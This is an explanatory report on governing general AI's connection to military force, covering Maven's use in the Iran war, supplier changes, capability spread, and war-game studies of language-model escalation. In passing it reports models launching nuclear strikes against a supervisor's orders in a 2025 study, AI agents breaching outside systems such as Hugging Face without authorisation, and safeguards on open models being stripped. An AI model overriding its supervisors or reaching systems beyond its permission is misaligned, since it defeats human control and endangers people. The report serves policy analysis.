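# Connecting general AI to military force: licensing some uses and banning others by capability level

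## What does it mean to connect general AI to military force, and how far has it gone?

Armed forces have used software to sort information and plan operations for half a century. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems, programs that analyse information or recommend actions to a person who decides, to the 1970s. Most of these programs did one job. A general AI model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can do many different tasks. "General" refers to that breadth and does not imply human-level ability. The most capable general models available at a given time are called frontier models.

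Connecting a general model to military force means arranging for its output to inform, recommend, direct or carry out the use of force. Some of the literature calls this coupling or integration. The definition covers a model that summarizes intercepted messages for an analyst, and would also cover one that flew an armed drone. An autonomous weapon system is closer to the drone example because it can select and engage targets without further human action once someone activates it. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, advise leaders, and order or withhold nuclear use. A nuclear-adjacent system cannot launch anything, but it can influence the decision to use nuclear weapons, for instance through early warning, intelligence analysis or strike planning.

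Governments may be unable to stop general AI from improving or spreading, but they still choose whether to connect it to weapons. One proposal would govern that choice with both licences and prohibitions. A licence allows a specific system to be used for a specific purpose, based on evidence. It has conditions and an expiry date, and it can be revoked. A prohibition bans a use regardless of test results. Licences suit bounded uses, which an authority limits in advance by task, place, time, target type and chain of command so that an assessor can estimate the worst failure. Which rules apply would depend partly on the model's capability level, a band on a scale of what it can do.

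Two American terms also recur in the debate. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is the US policy standard for control over the use of force, and it does not always require a person to approve each strike. Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) means checking that a system meets its specification and works in the conditions where troops will use it.

### A ladder of connection

Wood and colleagues argue that nobody should debate or regulate "military AI" as a single thing, because a criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another. They distinguish between intelligence processing, target recommendation, weapons with varying degrees of autonomy, and logistics and paperwork. Ranking such functions by how directly their output leads to force and how much harm an error could do gives a ladder with six rungs.

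| Rung | Example | Who acts last | Time that person has | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | A chatbot that drafts plans and reports (in use) | The staff member who edits the draft | Hours to weeks | Yes, by rewriting it |
| Intelligence analysis | A model that looks for patterns in reports and drone detections (in use) | The analyst who passes the finding on | Minutes to days | Usually, until someone acts on it |
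| Target recommendation | The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, with Claude inside it, ranking targets in Iran (2026) | The commander who approves the strike | Seconds to hours | Only until the weapon arrives |
| Control of a weapon | A drone that finishes its attack after losing contact with its operator (narrower AI) | The person who launched it | None after launch, unless a link survives | No |
| Nuclear-adjacent analysis | A model that condenses missile warnings into a briefing (hypothetical) | The leader who receives the briefing | Minutes, in a suspected attack | Only before the leader acts on it |
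| Nuclear launch | A system that orders retaliation by itself (hypothetical) | The machine | None | No |

At the lowest level, general AI does ordinary office work, such as drafting documents. A bad paragraph in such a draft takes someone an afternoon to fix. Nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Pentagon's chatbot platform to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) takes the example from the department's testimony to Congress, according to which the work traditionally took six to nine months and a much larger staff.

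At the next level, the line between administrative work and combat support is less clear. Lt Gen Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told a congressional committee that his troops used AI "bots" during the Iran war to convert top secret intelligence to a secret classification within seconds, so that drone operators could have it. The Telegraph India reports this alongside comments from two US Special Operations Command officials about using AI to take over administrative and mundane tasks. The task resembles clerical work, but the product went to people flying drones in a war, and a secret that the software releases by mistake can't be taken back.

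At the target-recommendation level, a person still approves each strike, and the main question becomes how much time that person has. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, who calls the window for operators to review the intelligence "exceedingly small". Feldstein doesn't say how many minutes operators have, and the American military has not published a figure.

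When AI controls a weapon, the human decision comes before the machine's. Someone who launches an autonomous drone cannot correct a choice it has not yet made, whereas an officer editing a draft or a commander approving a target acts after the model has done its work. Wood and colleagues distinguish three degrees of control: "last mile" software that takes over only when the operator's link fails, weapons that run a whole engagement alone, and software that steers a swarm of munitions together. For general models, this kind of control is still mostly a prospect. Adm Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, has said that he can see a future in which AI determines what targets to hit, provided that humans are confident it will deliver violence only where they intend it.

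The nuclear rungs are the highest because of the harm they could cause, even though a nuclear-adjacent model would only give advice and so has less direct power than a drone that picks its own target. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, which leaves a leader minutes to judge whether a warning is real. The top rung has a Cold War precedent in the "dead hand", a system that would retaliate even if an attack had killed the people with authority to order retaliation.

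### Why a general model does not stay on its rung

The original Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, was a typical single-task system. It used neural networks to recognise and classify objects in drone footage (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025, *Code, Command, and Conflict*). Such a network can be very good at finding trucks, but it cannot draft a budget or read an intercepted email, and it usually needs retraining on other data to do another job.

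In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) contrast systems that do one task and stay fixed with generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. They conclude that the old practice of testing a system once and fielding it indefinitely no longer works. A test result describes one version of a model on the tasks the testers thought to set, and a few months later the military may be using a different version for different tasks.

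The successor to Project Maven shows how easily a military AI system can gain new uses. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes tools built on language models that answer questions about uploaded documents, let users assemble their own assistants, and help staff process requests to share intelligence with allies. These run on the platform that commanders use to pick targets. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) lists logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budget data among its other uses. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. Marines can now file routine reports in the same software that helped to plan the bombing of Iran. *Defence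 AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats this spread across office and operational systems as deserving more attention than AI targeting, whose underlying principles it does not consider new.

Moving a general model up a rung therefore requires permission and engineering work, but no new hardware. Classified networks are physically and legally separate from ordinary ones, and a company has to adapt its model to them. In remarks quoted by CSIS, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he could not simply turn on other models when the department fell out with its only supplier. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said of removing a model that these systems "are not just plug and play". These obstacles weaken each time a network opens to another model, and a government can decide on its own to reduce them.

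### GenAI.mil: three million eligible users

The widest American deployment is at the lowest capability level. GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025, gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots. It started with Google's Gemini and added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. The platform handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Military Times says the platform is meant for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and cites Defense One's reporting that Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend the platform's models for combat.

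The often-quoted figure of three million is the number of people the platform is meant to serve; actual use is lower but has risen quickly. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in June that fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI and that the quality of the results was still an open question. By the end of August the department claimed more than 1.7 million unique users, a cumulative count that includes anyone who tried the platform once. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a stronger figure, which a senior official gave in late September. All these numbers come from the department, and none shows what people asked the models to do.

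Nor will the platform necessarily stay where it is. Users have built more than 100,000 custom agents on it, meaning assistants set up to carry out particular tasks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in the summer that the department was looking at taking GenAI.mil to higher classification levels, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. (Stanley's office has since become the "Super Intelligence Office", under a change of name that Newsroom America dates to November 2026.)

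### Maven, Claude and the campaign against Iran

Palantir, a data-integration company, builds the Maven Smart System for the Pentagon. In outline, the platform gathers data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 sources. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in the imagery with a yellow box, and human analysts check the labels. When a user selects a target, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and ranks them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user orders the strike from the same screen and then watches the results come in.

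Until 2024 the AI in this chain was mostly narrow. Palantir then added Claude, Anthropic's general model. Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer cited by CSIS, says language models can talk with analysts, help them interpret an enemy's intent and develop possible courses of action, and find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could also ask the combined system to list radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, they could have it read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

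The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American operation, Epic Fury, was the first large war in which the US military used a general model this way. Three sets of figures in circulation sound alike but measure different things.

According to CSIS, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the *Washington Post*, say Claude generated and prioritised roughly that many. But News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a smaller figure from the *Post*. Two unnamed people familiar with the system said it produced hundreds of possible targets during preparations, with coordinates and a ranking. No one has published how many of those were among the 1,000 struck, or how many of the 1,000 came from target files that human analysts had compiled over years.

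Stanley stated under oath that Maven had made it possible for US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in the first 96 hours. He made the statement in a lawsuit over a Mississippi power plant that supplies xAI's data centres, a case the government wanted dismissed. C4ISRNET (2026) reports that he called the example a testament to the efficiency made possible by a government version of Grok. CSIS, however, names Anthropic as the supplier of Maven's language models up to that point. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* quotes the filing as crediting the 96-hour result to Maven and mentioning Grok separately. Both models may have played a part. The filing was also meant to show that xAI's data centres matter to national security, which is a reason to treat its emphasis on Grok with some care.

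The third figure, 13,000 in 38 days, comes from a White House accounting of 8 April, which Klare reports. It counts targets struck, including more than 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Stanley repeated it at a conference in May. Some later accounts switch from targets to strikes. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* quotes him on 13,000 targets but also refers to 13,000 airstrikes, and a speaker on a panel at CFR, the American Council on Foreign Relations, described 13,000 strikes "with AI assistance". One target can take several strikes, and "assistance" could mean anything from proposing the target to sorting the aircraft's fuel data. The totals still indicate the pace, which averaged about 340 targets a day and was three times that on the first day.

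Usage data provides better evidence that the language model itself was heavily used. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use of Maven rose 89 percent from month to month during the operation, while peak daily consumption of tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, rose 4,425 percent to about 20 billion. This 45-fold increase is far too large to come from more people logging in. It is consistent with heavy use of generative tools, including automated agents, though the department declined to give specific examples of their output in Iran.

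Claims about labour saved need similar care. CSIS cites an assessment in which a targeting cell of about 20 people, using Maven, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. Tech Brew applies the figure of 20 to the Iran campaign, but the assessment dates from exercises in 2023 and 2024, before Claude joined the platform, so the saving it measured came from computer vision and from putting the data in one place. Evidence of savings from the later system comes mainly from its manufacturer, Palantir. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Shyam Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, said on American television that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If that is accurate, the planner can give each strike about 14 seconds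 of attention, although Sankar was describing preparation rather than final approval, and other people may review the plan afterwards.

Maven has kept growing. Defense One reports that all US combatant commands use it. CSIS estimates that it has about 80,000 users, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and the doubling rate that Palantir claims. In October 2026, a new agreement opened the system to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves. Previously, only selected Marine Corps units had access, through a single secret network.

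### From one supplier to eight

Until the spring of 2026, Anthropic was the only frontier AI company with models running in Maven's classified environment. Its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on how the models could be used pushed the department to find other suppliers. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and Reflection to deploy their technology on classified networks that the department labels Impact Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that Oracle joined the list a few hours later.

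The eight vendors are a mix of cloud providers, frontier laboratories and developers of open-source models, as Stanley told DefenseScoop, and they do not all offer rival models. Oracle, for example, is there chiefly for its computing infrastructure. Clearance is also weak evidence of use, and replacing Claude took longer than the announcement suggested. The Pentagon did not say until early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several people familiar with the matter had told the BBC that Claude was still in use the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Sankar says that the department now relies on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron.

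Maven kept its name and its place in the chain of command while the model inside it changed. A licence for "Maven" that did not specify the model would still have covered a system with different strengths and ways of failing.

### Israel, Ukraine, China and Russia

Outside the United States, the public evidence is thinner and mostly concerns narrower AI. The clearest case is Israel, whose Lavender and Gospel systems process satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage to produce targets. According to Tech Brew, a former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces said that one Israeli system could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously. Mishra and colleagues mention both systems while discussing what general-purpose models have made possible, but describe them as single-purpose data-processing tools. Israel's experience in Gaza is therefore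 evidence about target recommendation and the effects of speed, but weaker evidence about how general models behave in that role.

Ukraine has used Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines commercial satellite images with classified intelligence. Mishra and colleagues credit it with helping long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson in 2022. Most of its parts are specialised, such as vision models that track vehicles and language software that scans text for information about hostile forces. Users can also query the platform in plain language, which gives it some features of a general assistant. Clearview AI has offered Ukraine facial recognition, a very narrow form of AI, and other narrow software helps drones navigate.

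In the documented example from China, researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a general model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations automatically. This is university research on planning and training, which are low-level uses, and it does not show that the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, has put such a model into a targeting system. The Chinese leadership has made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technology, part of its plan to modernise the army by 2035, and Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request.

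Russia's best-known military AI is on board its drones. Ukrainian officials and outside analysts have described Russian attack drones that use image recognition to find targets, which is also single-task software on the weapon-control rung. It is harder for outsiders to establish whether Russian staffs use general models for intelligence or targeting, since those models would run on headquarters computers rather than on drones whose wreckage can be examined.

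A state or armed group may not need a procurement programme to put general AI to military use. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports Anthropic's disclosure that an Iran-linked adversary used Claude to try to target American naval forces. Both sides of the same war therefore used the company's model, one through a classified platform and the other by misusing a commercial product.

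### What the public does not know about nuclear use

No nuclear-armed state has announced that a general model can order a launch. It is much less clear whether such models support nuclear decisions. If all US combatant commands use Maven, then so does Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Defense One describes the commands' use as analysis of intelligence and operations data, which may or may not include work related to nuclear forces. CSIS's detailed account of the platform does not discuss Strategic Command. These accounts do not establish whether a language model summarises early-warning data, contributes to nuclear strike plans or drafts options for a president.

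An official list of systems inside NC3 might not settle the question either. An analyst in another command could ask a model to summarize a week of reports on an adversary's missile movements, and people could repeat the summary in one briefing after another until it reached someone advising on nuclear alert levels. By then it might carry no sign that a model wrote it.

A senator has complained of a similar lack of information about conventional uses. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) accuses the department of releasing "no meaningful information" about contractual guardrails and of failing to tell Congress and the public how it uses the tools. Warren is a critic of the war, and the department may brief some committees in secret. But if a senator has to ask in an open letter what rules govern models on classified networks, outside researchers are unlikely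 to find out whether one of those models already helps to interpret a nuclear warning.

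## Why regulate the connection rather than the AI itself?

The case for regulating the connection starts from a pessimistic view of what governments can do about the technology. It has four steps:

1. Capability spreads through commercial research and downloadable models, and governments find it hard to hold back.
2. To do harm by military means, a model also needs weapons, data links and someone with legal authority to use force.
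3. States own those things, and they grant access through procurement, accreditation and orders.
4. A state can therefore set a limit at that point even after the capability exists.

Some writers favour rules on particular uses without sharing the pessimism. Wood and colleagues object to regulating "military AI" as a single thing, and compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Rosen likewise warns in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust* (2024) that a law suited to one military application may not fit another.

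### How fast capability spreads

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months. The gap in score is about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of around three months in October 2025, so the gap has not been closing on this measure. The list also includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

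Government testers find longer lags. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. CAISI measured a lag of about eight months for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. On a public software benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 90 percent. On one that CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train on it, the scores were 42 and 80 percent. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

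Testers have also measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking, which has obvious military uses. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. The British and American institutes also tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models. AISI cautions against applying its results to other capabilities, which include target selection.

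All these estimates are under a year, which is short by military standards. After clearing new suppliers, the Pentagon took five months to confirm that it had stopped using Claude. Release is also permanent. AISI notes that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw the model, and users can strip out its safeguards.

### Could governments stop dangerous models at the source?

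In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must. Barnett thinks governments have the opportunity now but may lose it.

His plan targets training. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that would make the limit less effective and let rival states check that they comply. Training is easier to police than use because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

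Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose this option. He rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. The last group includes developing a catastrophically dangerous model, even if the developer never releases it. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and training leaves many copies on different machines, so a state that deleted a model would have no way to prove to a rival that it had done so.

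Better algorithms are in the same group. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 of the same chips in three years. At the high rate, it would need about three chips in two years. The range is so wide that nobody can say when a cap on training would stop working, and Barnett accepts that there are no clear points of no return. A government might recognise a threshold only after crossing it, so he recommends acting early.

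Barnett's paper doesn't support the claim that governments are powerless. A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. The first step of the argument is therefore partly a guess about political will. But his ratings show the value of a limit that still works once a dangerous model exists.

Such a limit can also become harder to impose. Barnett rates society's growing dependence on AI, including the military's, as difficult to reverse. A command that has planned its strikes with a general model for five years may no longer have the staff to plan them without one.

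### What a downloaded model lacks

A downloaded model comes without satellite feeds, access to a classified network, missiles or the authority to fire them. When the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven, it kept those other parts.

This step of the argument is weaker when the weapon is software or knowledge. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A hacker doesn't need a government's permission to use such an attack. Biological weapons raise a similar problem. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested, and that anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. A rule on connection therefore covers aircraft, missiles and nuclear forces much better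 than hacking or pathogens.

### Where a state can refuse

A government can refuse a connection at several stages. When it buys a system, it decides what the contract permits. It also decides whether to accredit the software, which means allowing it to run on a particular network. Without accreditation, a model cannot lawfully access that network's data. Commanders then issue orders about who may use the output and for what.

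Contracts reveal these choices early. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of how language models behave in military decisions, used contract data to choose which models to test. It describes the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI for AI agents in planning, targeting and secure command systems. American officials had therefore contracted for general AI in targeting more than seven months before the war with Iran.

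Contracts can also preserve a government's ability to change its mind. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) recommends checking them for clauses on performance and data rights, so that the military isn't stuck with a model it cannot inspect or update. The paper describes such governance measures as "deliberate frictions" and acknowledges that they slow approval. It also recommends continuing oversight after deployment, because a system that was ready when fielded can later become "un-ready".

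The American record shows that a state can control access and still grant it freely. Its power to refuse also covers only its own forces and contractors. Pentagon rules did not bind the Iran-linked group that used Claude to try to target American ships. Whether rival states would accept similar limits and let others check them is a separate problem.

### Objections

Many critics doubt that anyone can separate military AI from civilian AI. Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and civilian power stations run on low-enriched fuel while bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI has no comparable difference to measure, because the same models, training techniques and hardware serve both purposes. Dasdan calls it "structurally impossible" to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI.

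Dasdan argues that military and civilian AI are "identical technologies with different deployment contexts". A rule on connection regulates the deployment context, so it is consistent with everything he says about the technology. An official only has to show that a model is in a targeting platform, not that it differs from the one that writes job advertisements. His objection is much stronger against a ban on developing military models.

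Some of it still applies, because Maven handles both readiness reports and targets, so the boundary between permitted and forbidden uses may run through a single program. Foreign governments can see even less because, as Rosen points out, AI need not change a weapon's physical signature and many weapons switch between modes with and without AI. Dasdan also argues that competition defeats restraint, citing the growth in Russian and Ukrainian drone use from dozens to thousands a month within two years, despite international talks. This evidence concerns deployment, so it also counts against rules on connection. However, it comes from a full-scale war, where restraint is hardest, and his paper is preliminary and mainly concerns future systems at or above human level.

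The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also uses nuclear arms control as its main reference, but concedes that no historical analogy fully captures AI and argues that traditional arms control is not ready for AI.

General models can also influence a decision without any formal connection, when staff consult a chatbot and repeat its answer in a briefing. Existing law may not cover this. Rosen notes that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare, but that decision-support software may not count as either. Rules for military organisations can also leave out civilian intelligence agencies that help find targets.

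Defining connection broadly enough to include informing a decision would bring advice from a model under the rule legally. Armed forces can also log queries on their own networks and require staff to label analysis that came from a model. These measures would not detect an officer using a personal phone. The rule would work best close to the weapon, because a launcher needs an electronic command, which a paraphrased chatbot answer can't provide. It would be weakest for advice, which is also the most likely way for a general model to affect a nuclear decision.

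Another worry is that the state would be regulating itself. Rosen observes that states are reluctant to ban useful AI applications and unwilling to be open about sensitive ones. She also cites Kenneth Payne, a member of an international commission on military AI, who argues that adding nothing to existing law may sometimes be the most responsible course, because stricter rules could give an enemy a decisive advantage. An official who agrees with Payne could grant every licence and believe that doing so was responsible.

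Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, agree that AI reaches the military through identifiable institutional choices, but they would give a veto to researchers and the communities that military AI harms. To illustrate the need for a veto, they calculate the enforceable share of responsibility as *α*ⁿ⁻¹/*n*, where *n* is the number of actors who share responsibility and *α* is the probability that each coordinates. With their default values of six actors and a coordination probability of 0.95, the share is about 13 percent. The model cannot prove that a veto helps, because it assumes that a binding veto raises the share to 100 percent.

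Hospitals and universities run review boards that can stop their own researchers' experiments. An institution can evidently restrain itself if the people with the power to refuse don't benefit from approval. Secrecy makes this harder to arrange in defence, but a legislature or an independent office could still hold a veto.

Finally, an AI can connect to a system without anyone having decided to connect it. In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems without authorisation, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* attributes the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI. Armed forces can isolate their networks and restrict what an agent can reach. But a licence binds only people who apply for one, so preventing unauthorised access also depends on how developers test and contain their models.

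### What other limits would reach

The main alternatives cover harms that a rule on connection misses, and each leaves a gap of its own.

| Limit | What it reaches that a rule on connection does not | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | Dangerous models before anyone can steal, release or misuse them | Military use of models that already exist |
| Control of chips | Developers and states that would never apply for a licence | Running a finished model on a few chips |
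| Ban on all military use of general AI | Low-risk uses that could later expand into targeting or informal advice | Civilian development, and misuse by people outside the armed forces |

A cap on training would do the most to prevent catastrophe, but it would do little about the models already in use. Barnett would let people keep running existing systems, which he assumes are not catastrophically dangerous. Those systems include the models now in Maven. He also argues that lasting restraint requires international verification, since a state that slows down alone risks falling behind.

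Chip controls mainly serve to enforce such a cap. Barnett suggests chips that report their own location, tighter export controls on chip-making equipment, and renting out computing power through the cloud instead of selling chips to small buyers. He expects states to resist inspections of military data centres, where a rival would probably run its military models.

A complete ban on military use would be simple to administer inside a government, because any general model on a military network would break the rule and nobody would have to judge whether a model was safe enough. But the ban would also forbid low-risk uses such as drafting reports, where the worst result is a badly written report. In 2024, before the Pentagon gave its whole workforce access to chatbots, Rosen thought an outright ban was unlikely.

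Governments can also regulate developers without capping what they train. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures. Between 62 and 87 percent, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before deployment would be effective. One of those risks was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, much of which could occur without any military connection. The survey records opinions, and only 8 percent of the experts came from industry. Current American practice is narrower than the audits they supported. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber risk reviews of certain closed models and reportedly does not cover open ones.

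Rules on connection therefore complement rules on development but cannot replace them. They can keep an unreliable model out of a missile battery, but they cannot stop someone from using the same model to attack a hospital's computers. But a government can apply them to its own forces now, without waiting for a treaty. The officials who grant licences would still need to know what a model can do. Barnett's proposals include mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents, protection for whistleblowers and possibly resident inspectors at AI companies. Without such rules, officials would have to rely on their own tests and on whatever the supplier chose to tell them.

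## What goes wrong when general models help decide on the use of force?

Armed forces rarely publish what their AI systems recommend, so most public evidence comes from war games. In a war game, players act as leaders or commanders in an imaginary crisis, read a briefing and choose what to do. Researchers now give these roles to language models and count how often the models escalate, which means choosing a more violent or threatening action than before.

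### War games with models as players

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight fictional nations, with the same model playing all eight in each run. Each nation had a short history and a set of goals, some of which conflicted. On each of 14 simulated days, the model picked actions for each nation from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (peace, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

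The researchers scored every action by severity, with −2 points for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted when.

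GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack, and such attacks made up about 0.2 percent or less of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They made up around 7 percent of actions by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for one attack.

These models are now several generations old, and Rivera and colleagues offered the study as a proof of concept. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises a 2025 study that found similar results in 12 later models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1. In that study, stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk, and models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

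People also escalate in war games, so a model's record is more informative when compared with a human one. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, playing the same game. The experts had military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds. Players advised a US president during a stand-off between a US carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. In the second half of the game, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the players had to decide again how to respond. Each model simulated whole teams, including their discussions, for 80 games in each version of the test.

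The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were less like the experts. Some of the differences were towards restraint. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting.

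The briefing listed the president's priorities, with protecting American lives first and avoiding escalation third. GPT-3.5 fired at the Chinese vessels more often when the researchers included that list than when they left it out.

Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in the simulated discussions, with team members stating their preferences and hardly ever disagreeing. Telling a model that everyone on the team was a strict pacifist, or that everyone was an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the team's choices. These three models would therefore have been of little use to a commander who wanted to simulate an argument between advisers.

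In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had three much newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

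In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and aimed at forces on the battlefield. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. About three-quarters of the games included a threat to attack the enemy's homeland with strategic weapons. Eight of the 30 options involved some concession or surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. Threats seldom worked, as the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action.

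GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost every open-ended game but won three-quarters of those with a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale where tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and all-out war is 1,000. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one.

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those cases and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

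The rules of the game explain some of this. Whichever side escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins outright, so a player who wants to win has good reason to escalate. Payne didn't run the game with people to see whether they would do the same. The deadlines belonged to different crisis stories, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to make all of his findings statistically secure.

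### Does a game predict advice in a real crisis?

Two later experiments help with this question, because they also tested GPT-5.2 but under different rules.

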